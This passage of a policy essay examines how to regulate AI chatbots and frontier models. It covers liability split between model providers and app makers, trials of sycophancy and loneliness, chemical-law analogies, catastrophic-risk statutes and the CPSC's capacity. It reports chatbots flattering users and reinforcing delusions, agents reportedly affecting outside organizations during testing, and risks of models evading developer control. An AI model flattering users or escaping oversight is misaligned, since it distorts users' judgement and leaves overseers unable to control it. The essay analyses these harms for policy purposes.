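Now suppose the regulator requires the app maker to reach a safety level of 0.49. The provider can spend nothing on safety, because it knows the app maker will have to meet the minimum on its own. The app maker complies, since it still earns a tiny profit, and the product ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.50. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Near the bottom of that range, safety falls by almost a quarter.

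| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Provider's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the app maker | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the app maker | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the app maker | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, the app maker and the provider would each gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so, because each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half of the extra revenue. Rules that bind both companies solve this problem and can make the product safer and both companies richer. A stricter rule for the app maker alone also improves safety, but it shifts the app maker's profit to the provider.

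Laufer and colleagues proved that in every game of this simple type where the companies share revenue, some weak rule for the app maker will backfire. They also found the effect in simulations that added performance as a second quality. In an example with one provider and three app makers, regulating only the app makers made two of the three products less safe.

These results come from a model, not from measurements of the AI industry. The model assumes that companies invest in safety without regulation only because customers pay for it, which matters a lot for diffuse harm. Customers may well pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass them, but Rose's argument suggests that they will pay little to avoid a harm that affects one user in a thousand. If unregulated safety is already close to zero, a weak rule can't reduce it much. The danger that a weak rule will backfire is therefore greatest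 for problems that customers notice, and smaller for the rare injuries that most need regulation.

The model still gives legislators a reason to be careful with laws that apply only to the company that runs a chatbot. If such a law requires a basic crisis filter, a provider might do less of its own training on conversations about suicide. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring providers to test for hazards that appear in many products, such as safeguards that fail in long conversations, and requiring app makers to test for hazards specific to their own product and audience.

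### Suppliers of parts and suppliers of models

Product liability already divides responsibility between the makers of parts and the makers of finished goods. In many American courts, a component maker is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a design that turned out to be dangerous. A company that sells a sound electric motor is not responsible when a customer builds it into a badly designed saw.

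DuPont, for example, supplied the Teflon in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that DuPont was not liable, because the implant company had designed the product and Teflon was not defective in itself. But the cost of such lawsuits had already led DuPont to stop supplying makers of permanent implants, and in 1998 Congress gave suppliers of implant materials special protection. If every model provider were liable for every app built on its model, some might refuse to serve small medical or educational companies whose products do a lot of good.

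The European Union's new liability directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component makes the whole product defective. The component manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the product's design or in the product manufacturer's instructions. When both companies are liable, victims can recover full compensation from either, so they don't have to work out how much each contributed.

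A hosted model is usually more involved in the final product than Teflon is in an implant. It composes the bear's answers, and its provider can change it after sale or cut off a customer, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. Kumma's answers about matches also depended on which model it used. These facts support holding providers more responsible than ordinary suppliers. The app maker still chose to put a general-purpose model in a toy for small children, and a provider that had clearly warned against this would have a good defence.

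### Agents that act on vague instructions

Leicht expects this division of responsibility to break down as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, become more independent. People now generally blame the user for misusing a product and the developer if it causes harm when used as advertised. Both judgements get harder if an agent works for many people at once, or if its instructions are so vague that it is not clearly acting for anyone. Leicht also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who opposes strict liability for advanced AI on the grounds that developers cannot predict in detail what their systems will do, so the threat of paying for every injury could stop them from releasing anything.

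The law has long dealt with employees, who are also unpredictable agents. A delivery company generally has to pay if its driver hits a cyclist on the job, even though it could not have predicted the accident. It chose the driver and the schedule, and it profits from the deliveries. Similarly, a company that releases an AI agent can limit the damage from its mistakes without foreseeing each one, by capping what the agent spends, restricting what it can access, or making it ask before doing anything irreversible.

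Suppose a man tells an agent to keep his father's prescriptions stocked, and it orders the same blood thinner from two pharmacies under different brand names. The son could hardly have been expected to warn it against this. The app maker could have prevented the mistake most cheaply, by having a pharmacist confirm each new order, so it should probably bear most of the cost. The provider should share the cost if the model was known to confuse brand names and nobody had told the app maker. Ball's concern about strict liability is more convincing here, since having to pay for every mistake could drive a company to abandon a useful service. New Jersey's chatbot bill has the same problem.

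Some agents may have no responsible company behind them. If somebody copies an open-weight model, sets it running on rented computers and disappears, a victim has nobody to sue and a regulator has nobody to send an order to. Leicht's alternative is more promising for such cases. It would regulate the inputs to AI through rules for model developers and policies on who controls computing power and data. But those rules would not cover what a toy company's bear should say to a child who asks for matches. Leicht accepts that some preventable scams and crimes would continue as a trade-off for technological change, a large concession when the products have more than a billion users.

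## Effects that no single product causes

Product law may also be too weak for harms that many products cause together, and Leicht gives smartphones as an example. Suppose that phones and social media did damage teenagers' mental health. The damage would have come from the spread of phones and apps among children and from the way recommendation feeds worked, not from any single app. A regulator who tested the first iPhone would have found nothing wrong. Leicht compares this to the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which no single grain turns a few grains into a heap. Similarly, no single product release would have given regulators a reason to intervene.

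Researchers still disagree about how much phones are to blame, and Leicht's argument applies only if they are the cause. But the claim that stricter product regulation would have achieved nothing is too strong. A rule against autoplay or night-time notifications for children could have covered every app at once, without anyone having to work out which app caused the harm. Justifying such a rule early enough would have been much harder.

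AI raises similar worries. People may come to depend on its advice, lose skills they no longer practise and spend less time with friends. Their writing and opinions may also grow more alike.

### Acceptable answers and a harmful course of use

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read any one of them would approve it. But over many sessions the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps endorsing the same one, until the user has trouble considering any other.

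Li and colleagues think safety assessments tend to overlook such harms because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. The idea builds on Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, though the harm here can fall far short of a threat to humanity. They give three reasons why it is hard to see:

- **Visibility.** An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and study it, but a gradual loss of confidence or independence leaves no such record.
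- **Attribution.** If someone becomes isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, the isolation may have led to the chatbot, or both.
- **Measurement.** Researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a comparison. An average can hide a group that is doing badly, but searching through many groups produces false alarms.

Li and colleagues don't claim that repeated use is generally harmful, that chatbots affect people the way social media does, or that these risks are as severe as existential ones. They describe how flattery might encourage a user to reveal secrets that a company could then exploit, but acknowledge that no study has established the whole sequence. They also accept that good advice is supposed to change people, so anyone who alleges harm has to specify the bad outcome and show that AI use contributed to it.

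This makes the paper a better argument for research than for any particular restriction. Its main practical proposal is still sensible. A company that sells a chatbot for companionship or regular personal advice should provide evidence about sustained use, while a company that sells a tool for isolated tasks need not.

### Trials that last for weeks

Randomly assigning people to different chatbots is the best way to separate cause from coincidence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which randomly assigned people to use voice or text and to discuss different kinds of topics. Heavier users tended to be lonelier. An early version of the paper reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than people who typed, but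 the updated version found no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Fang and colleagues also asked participants for at least five minutes of use a day, and the average was only 5.3 minutes. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the results are weak evidence about a teenager who talks to an AI companion all evening.

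In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's friendliness much more precisely. They found a direction in an open-weight model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, then adjusted it to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

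At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the warmer versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing.

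Despite this attachment, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or social health, which included loneliness. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They call this a signal of dependency. The finding deserves follow-up, but "dependency" is a strong word for a pattern in questionnaire scores over a month.

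In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered past sessions, some had a profile of the user, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization, though personalization did affect what people shared and how they sought advice. Five days is short, but a regulator would have trouble using these results to justify a limit on memory alone as a way to reduce attachment.

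Some trials found that chatbots had no effect on loneliness or reduced it slightly. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers assigned 296 first-term university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

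Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, had a better result with Flourish, a well-being app built around a chatbot called Sunnie. They gave it to about half of 486 American students for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also reported more positive feelings. Depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Two of the researchers work for the company and a third owns shares in it. Students on the waiting list got nothing in place of the app, so the benefit could have come partly from taking part in something.

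The chatbots' different purposes may also explain the results. The one in the two-week study acted as a friend, while Sunnie suggested things to do with other people, such as paying someone a compliment. If that is the reason, "Do chatbots make people lonely?" is too broad a question for a regulator.

### Flattery and judgement

The experimental evidence on sycophancy is stronger. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

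In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right, and about half a point lower on willingness to apologize or repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. People also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the flattering chatbot more. Cheng and colleagues measured only what people intended to do after one conversation, so some may still have apologized later.

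In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The table compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

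| Outcome with the flattering chatbot | Effect size | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller preference for friends and family over AI for advice | 0.19 | Yes |
| Lower satisfaction with social life | 0.20 | Yes |
| Less time with other people | 0.03 | No |
| Feeling less understood by other people | 0.08 | No |
| Change in intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |

The flattering chatbot seems to have made people a little less satisfied with their friends, though it did not make them withdraw from those friends. Ordinary use might have less effect, because the researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. In another of their experiments, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three styles wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company that reduces flattery may therefore lose customers. Users' ratings also helped make GPT-4o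 flatter people, until OpenAI reversed the update.

The effect of 0.20 standard deviations was only the difference between 5.70 and 5.51 on the seven-point scale, but a small shift in an average can greatly increase the number of people at the extreme. If satisfaction follows a bell curve and 5% of people are badly dissatisfied with their social lives, then a fall of 0.20 standard deviations for everyone would raise that share to about 7.4%, which is 2.4 million more people among 100 million users. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts, or whether it is as large for people who are already unhappy. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that the effect could grow or level off over months.

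### Studies that last for a year

So far, longer studies have observed how much people choose to use AI rather than assigning them an amount. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used companions intensively at the start tended to remain heavy users, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. This association was mainly explained by spending less time with people in person.

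Zhang and colleagues think companion chatbots may displace human company. Their results fit that explanation but can't establish it, because the study measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey. Someone who had lost a friend might have become unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. The associations were also very small, at 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return. In the three-week trial, which assigned the flattering chatbot at random, the time people spent with others hardly changed.

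Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to work out whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, they surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question, an increase in chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse. They urge caution about both results because the analysis was exploratory.

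Studies disagree about whether chatbots make people lonelier, and the evidence is too weak to justify keeping chatbots from adults. The evidence that chatbots' flattery distorts judgement is good enough to justify limiting flattery in products for children, though most of that evidence comes from adults and no experiment lasted more than a few weeks.

### Lost skills and similar stories

Dependence on advice and loss of skill are easier to test than loneliness, because researchers can take the AI away and see what happens. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in a 2025 study. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely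 avoided the later loss. A tester who scored the chatbots' answers one at a time would have preferred the ordinary version, even though students learned less from it.

Skilled adults may have the same problem. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors working without AI at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so other changes could explain some of the fall. A regulator who tested only the detector would probably not have noticed the fall.

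Personal advice is harder to study this way because there are usually no exam results to compare. Akbulut and colleagues cite a trial in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. The trial found that the advice did not make them better off. People can follow advice without being dependent on it. To show dependence, a study would have to test separately whether they had become worse at deciding without the advice.

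Work can become more similar across a population without harming any individual user. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, especially when the writer was not very creative, but those stories were also about a tenth more similar to one another. Each writer could reasonably want the help even if it left readers with less variety overall.

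Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that when people wrote about social media with a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, their essays and their own stated views moved towards that side. If millions of people use one assistant with a slight bias, their opinions could all shift in the same direction. To detect this, a regulator would have to compare thousands of users' writing over time, because checking whether each suggestion was reasonable would not reveal the shift.

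### Ambient and personal exposure

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying these effects the way scientists study air pollution. Those scientists distinguish ambient exposure, the pollution in the air that everyone in a city shares, from personal exposure, the pollution one person breathes in, which depends partly on where that person lives and works. For AI, personal exposure means choosing to use a system, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure includes exposure to the algorithms that rank the news, review insurance claims or decide who waits longest in an emergency department. People who have never used a chatbot can therefore have a lot of exposure to AI.

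The distinction helps a regulator choose a remedy. Education or parental controls can reduce personal exposure, but people can't avoid an insurer's software by using their phones less. The distinction also shows why short trials can miss long-term effects. Parikh and colleagues compare these trials to studying diet by serving one meal in a laboratory, which may reveal how the body handles sugar but not what twenty years of sugary meals do. The models tested may also be out of date by the time the results appear.

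A longer trial would not completely solve the problem, because one person's use can affect others. Suppose using an AI companion makes people two points lonelier on a loneliness scale, and having friends who use one makes people another point lonelier because those friends call less often. In a town where use is common, users would be three points lonelier than before and non-users one point lonelier. A trial comparing the two groups would find a two-point difference and miss the one-point increase in both.

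Parikh and colleagues propose measuring chronic effects by following large groups of people and recording how often they use AI, for what purpose and how much they rely on it. In their example, researchers recruit 13- to 17-year-olds never diagnosed with depression, track their chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and app logs, and count new cases. They also suggest using changes in law or in a company's safety filters as natural experiments. They say no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health, so such studies would have to start almost from nothing.

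Parikh and colleagues recognize that the comparison with pollution can mislead. Smoke has no health benefits, while AI can help a patient prepare for an appointment, and moderate use might be better than none or heavy use. Some borderline cases also don't fit their categories. Someone who scrolls through health posts chooses to open the app but not what the algorithm shows.

### Lead, pesticides and PFAS

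Chemical regulators have dealt for decades with harms that can't be traced to a single product. A doctor who finds lead in a child's blood usually can't tell which product it came from. American refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s, and by the 1970s children were taking in lead from car exhausts, paint, food, water and dust. When the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, sued, arguing that the agency had to show that lead from car exhausts was dangerous by itself.

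In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court voted five to four to reject the argument that the EPA had to show that lead from petrol was dangerous by itself. The court compared this to asking how much harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does in an overdose. The EPA could act because lead from petrol added significantly to people's total exposure, which was already dangerous, and it did not have to wait for proof of actual injury. Average blood lead among Americans fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

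Pesticide law adds up exposures explicitly. Since 1996, American regulators who set limits on residues in food have had to consider a person's exposure from food, water and use at home, and the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. Toxicologists often use a simple sum:

combined risk = *d*₁/*L*₁ + *d*₂/*L*₂ + *d*₃/*L*₃ + …

Here *d* is the dose of each pesticide and *L* is the dose that would be acceptable on its own. If the total exceeds one, the combined dose is too high. A child who takes in three such pesticides, each at 40% of its limit, has a total of 1.2, even though each product is within its limit. The method is slow to apply. The agency took until 2006 to finish its combined assessment of the organophosphates, about 30 insecticides that attack the same enzyme in the nervous system.

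PFAS are a group of thousands of synthetic chemicals that make pans non-stick and jackets waterproof, and many last for decades in water and soil. After manufacturers phased out one called PFOA, some replaced it with GenX, which also proved toxic in animal tests. Legislators responded by regulating PFAS as a group. European drinking-water law limits the combined concentration of 20 PFAS to 0.1 micrograms per litre. Minnesota will ban most products with intentionally added PFAS from 2032, unless the state decides that a use is currently unavoidable. Manufacturers are probably right to object that some PFAS are much less dangerous than others, but testing thousands of chemicals one at a time would take far too long.

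### Combined rules for chatbots

The closest AI equivalent to the lead rule would be a limit on flattery that applied to every large chatbot. A regulator would need good evidence that flattery harms users and that a company's chatbot flatters them, but would not have to show which company had damaged which friendship. It could measure flattery with the Reddit test used by Cheng and colleagues, as the share of cases in which a chatbot approves of behaviour that most people consider wrong. A common limit would also protect companies from losing customers to a more flattering rival. However, Reddit users can misjudge behaviour, and an American rule about a chatbot's opinions would face a serious free-speech challenge.

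An equivalent of the pesticide sum would count a teenager's use across all products. Someone who spends an hour a day on each of four companion apps could stay within every app's two-hour limit and still spend four hours with companions. No single company can see the total, but the phone could add it up without sending the conversations anywhere. But an hour of algebra help is not equivalent to an hour of simulated romance, and nobody has good figures for the *L* of either. For now, the evidence better supports measuring combined use, perhaps with a limit that parents can choose to set, than imposing a legal maximum.

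A group rule would cover related features together, so that a company couldn't replace a banned plea to stay with a slightly different one. New York's list of forbidden companion features already works somewhat like this. But a broad group could include useful products. Flourish, an app that seems to have helped students a little, has a friendly chatbot with a name and rewards regular use with badges and streaks, so a ban on friendly characters and rewards would cover it. Legislators could exempt a product if independent trials showed a benefit, much as Minnesota exempts PFAS that people cannot yet do without.

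The court in the lead case allowed the government to act before it had proof of injury, but lead was known to be poisonous, and some of the damage it does to a child's brain is permanent. The effects of flattery, by contrast, might wear off in a week. A limit that is cheap to implement and easy to reverse, such as reducing flattery for minors, should therefore need less evidence than one that takes chatbots away. Before taking chatbots away, legislators should want trials that last at least several months, include a group without a chatbot, and let participants use the product as much as heavy users do. Researchers with no stake in the product should be able to repeat the result.

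Such trials would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, researchers need about 400 people per group. For an effect of 0.05, which could still matter across a billion users, they need about 6,300 per group. An AI company could easily recruit that many, but a university would probably need public money.

New York's law will change the chatbots used by a teenager's friends as well as the teenager's own, so researchers could use it to study effects that trials of individuals miss. They could compare changes in loneliness and friendship in New York with those in a neighbouring state such as Pennsylvania. They could not isolate the effect of flattery, because the law introduces age checks and other limits at the same time. They would also need to survey teenagers in both states before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, less than a month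 away.

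## Joining consumer rules to catastrophic-risk rules

Pharmacies sell weak hydrogen peroxide for cleaning cuts and bleaching hair, but terrorists have used concentrated hydrogen peroxide to make bombs. The European Union therefore regulates it under two sets of rules. Chemical law requires warning labels, while a separate law on explosives generally bars companies from selling solutions stronger than 12% to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Because both sets of rules apply, regulators did not have to classify hydrogen peroxide as either a household chemical or a weapon.

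Legislators can also apply both consumer rules and catastrophic-risk rules to general-purpose models. The same model might help a child with chemistry homework and an attacker with a chemical weapon. A shop can stock a weak solution of a chemical without stocking the strong one, but a developer usually trains one model for everybody, so both sets of rules have to apply to the same company at the same time.

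### What the catastrophic-risk laws cover

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A catastrophic risk, under the law, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model:

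- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and a report with each new frontier model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a model that escaped its developer's control. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require a model to pass any test.

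New York's RAISE Act will apply from 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any risks found. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice lists four risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

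| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
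| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Europe and California differ more in their fines than in the duties they impose. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million in Europe but only $1 million for a violation in California, an amount it might treat as a minor expense.

### A scattered harm and an unsold model

Suppose a faulty update makes a popular chatbot encourage people's delusions, and 3,600 of them come to serious harm before the company withdraws it. That is 72 times the number of victims in California's definition. A lawyer could argue that one update is a single incident, but the harm would still fall outside the definition, because encouraging delusions is not a cyberattack, help with a weapon or an escape from control. Any suicides among the victims would not make it murder either, because California treats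 encouraging a suicide as a different crime.

The model might also be too small for the rules to cover. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because of the model's flattery, yet outside researchers' rough estimates put GPT-4o below California's training threshold. Companion apps can run on much smaller models. Although a training threshold is a reasonable proxy for a model's ability to help design a pathogen, it is a poor one for its ability to keep a lonely teenager talking.

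European law leaves a smaller gap here. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and depends partly on how widely people use a model. A single death can also count as a serious incident, which the provider must report. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could therefore ask a large provider about delusions as well as weapons. It would have less power over a companion app built on a small model.

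Consumer law has the opposite gap. A developer may use a powerful model to write code or run experiments for months before selling it, and may never sell some models at all. Until a model is sold, there is no customer to warn or product to recall, but an employee could still steal it, or it could attack another company's computers while running a task. Leicht lists loss of control over such internal models among the most serious risks that product regulation misses. Another is that a developer racing its rivals might release an unsafe product and accept the penalty.

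SB 53 partly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from that use. The public doesn't see these summaries and the state can't easily check them, but they do reach someone outside the company. The EU's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models developed for internal use, and that the Commission is looking into incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reportedly affected outside organizations during testing. Those organizations had not bought anything, so a law that protects customers would have done little for them.

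### Why recall and compensation fail for extreme harm

A recall normally starts after somebody has been hurt. Three poisoned toddlers were enough to alert doctors to the danger of laundry packets, while nearly all the other children in the country were still safe. With a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, the first case could be the disaster itself. There may be near misses, such as the incidents during testing, but regulators will hear about them only if companies have to report events that injured nobody.

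The remedy may also come too late. If a chatbot gives an attacker working instructions for a weapon, the attacker still has them after the company switches the model off.

Compensation has a different weakness, which economists call the judgement-proof problem. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the loss it expects from a disaster is

company's expected loss = *p* × the smaller of *L* and *A*

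where *p* is the yearly probability of the disaster, *L* is the total damage and *A* is the company's assets. In the earlier example, a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year would cause $5 trillion in damage. If the company has $100 billion, society's expected loss is $50 billion a year, but the company's is only $1 billion. A safeguard that cost $2 billion a year and halved the risk would save society $25 billion. It would save the company $500 million, so liability alone would not persuade the company to pay for it.

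Compulsory insurance helps with medium-sized disasters. Under a 1957 American law, each nuclear reactor's operator buys about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for AI developers would give them a reason to watch one another, but $16 billion would cover only about 0.3% of a $5 trillion loss.

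In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another method, in which courts would award punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If one in a thousand accidents of a certain kind would cause the $5 trillion disaster, a company responsible for a harmless one would pay an extra $5 billion, which it could afford. But the method depends on an accident happening first, a court guessing the odds of disaster, and the Supreme Court relaxing its limits on punitive damages.

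None of these methods can replace precautions. The main protection against extreme harm has to come from rules that apply while the developer trains and tests the model, even though regulators will have little experience to base them on.

### Three ways to combine the rules

Aviation regulators certify each type of aircraft and, separately, each airline. An airline can have exhausted pilots or a plane with a design fault, and either problem can occur without the other. AI law could similarly place some duties on the developer as an organisation and attach others to each product. The developer would have to secure its models, assess them for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers, whether or not it sold anything. A company that makes an AI teddy bear or a companion app would have to test for the hazards of that product.

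Leicht favours regulating developers as organisations, with much less control of outputs. These rules suit risks like model theft, since only the developer can secure the model. But Curl and Rozenshtein point out that rules applied further up the supply chain tend to be blunter. A developer told to prevent emotional dependence might make its model colder for everyone, including businesses that use it to summarise contracts, while an app maker could limit the change to its companion chatbot. California already roughly divides its rules this way, with SB 53 for large developers and its chatbot laws for consumer products.

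Another design would set duties by the number of users as well as by capability.

| | Few users | Many users |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | Ordinary product and consumer law | Tests for consumer hazards, audits and published harm rates |
| More capable model | Catastrophic-risk duties, starting before release | Both sets of duties |

European law already uses audience size in this way. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess risks that include harm to children and to mental well-being, undergo yearly audits, and give approved researchers access to data. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also consider how many users a model has when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk.

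A user threshold keeps costs down for small companies, but it can miss a dangerous product with a small audience. If an app for depressed teenagers has 100,000 users and seriously harms one in a thousand, it hurts 100 people, as many as a general assistant that harms one in a million of its 100 million users. The rules should therefore consider who uses an app as well as how many people do. A company that sells companionship to children could face the stricter tests however few users it has.

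The third design is to share incident data between the two systems. Suppose a model's safeguards weaken after fifty messages. The fault might first appear when a teenager gets advice on self-harm, and later when an attacker gets advice on explosives. A consumer agency would hear about the teenager and a security agency about the attacker, and they might not realise that the same safeguard had failed. The EU already splits incident reports between national authorities and the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require public disclosure of incidents.

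A shared database would need limits on who can see it and what it contains. A report explaining exactly how somebody obtained instructions for a nerve agent should not be available to every product inspector. The agencies could share the model version, the safeguard that failed and the length of the conversation, while a small security team kept the rest. Limits are also needed to protect privacy. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter objecting that the consumer agency's new hospital-data system would collect records on 10,000 conditions, some of which, such as reactions to childhood vaccines, have nothing to do with consumer products. A chatbot database could also expand to include unrelated records unless the law listed what it may contain.

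Who runs the database may also matter. Since 1976, American pilots have reported near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to the aviation regulator. AI engineers might be more candid with a similar body than with a regulator.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission's capacity

These designs all need a consumer regulator, and the obvious candidate in the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, is in poor shape. It has nearly $151 million a year, or about 45 cents per American, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026). The administration has asked Congress to cut that to $135 million in fiscal year 2027, with 459 staff. The agency had about 545 staff in 2024, according to Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements recalls and recent enforcement actions*.

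The administration also wants to move the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would require an act of Congress. The move might bring product inspectors closer to experts on suicide and addiction, whose knowledge a chatbot regulator would need. It would also end the agency's separate existence. The National Consumers League (2026) and 138 other organisations and advocates have urged Congress to reject the move.

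The commission had only one member for most of the past year. In May 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats without giving a cause. One of the two remaining Republicans, Douglas Dziak, left that August after voting to delegate almost all the commission's powers to the other, Peter Feldman. While Feldman was the only member, Mondaq noted that no court had ruled on whether this delegation was legal. Two new members, Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze, joined in August and September 2026 and restored the quorum of three, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Feldman remains acting chairman. His term ended in October, but he can legally stay for up to another year.

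The law also says that a president may remove commissioners only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but this protection probably no longer holds. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress cannot give members of the Federal Trade Commission this protection. The ruling concerned only that agency, but National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules FTC Commissioner Can Be Fired* (2026) predicts that the president will also win the cases over the product-safety firings. A commissioner who wanted to recall a chatbot would then have to consider the president's relationship with the company that made it.

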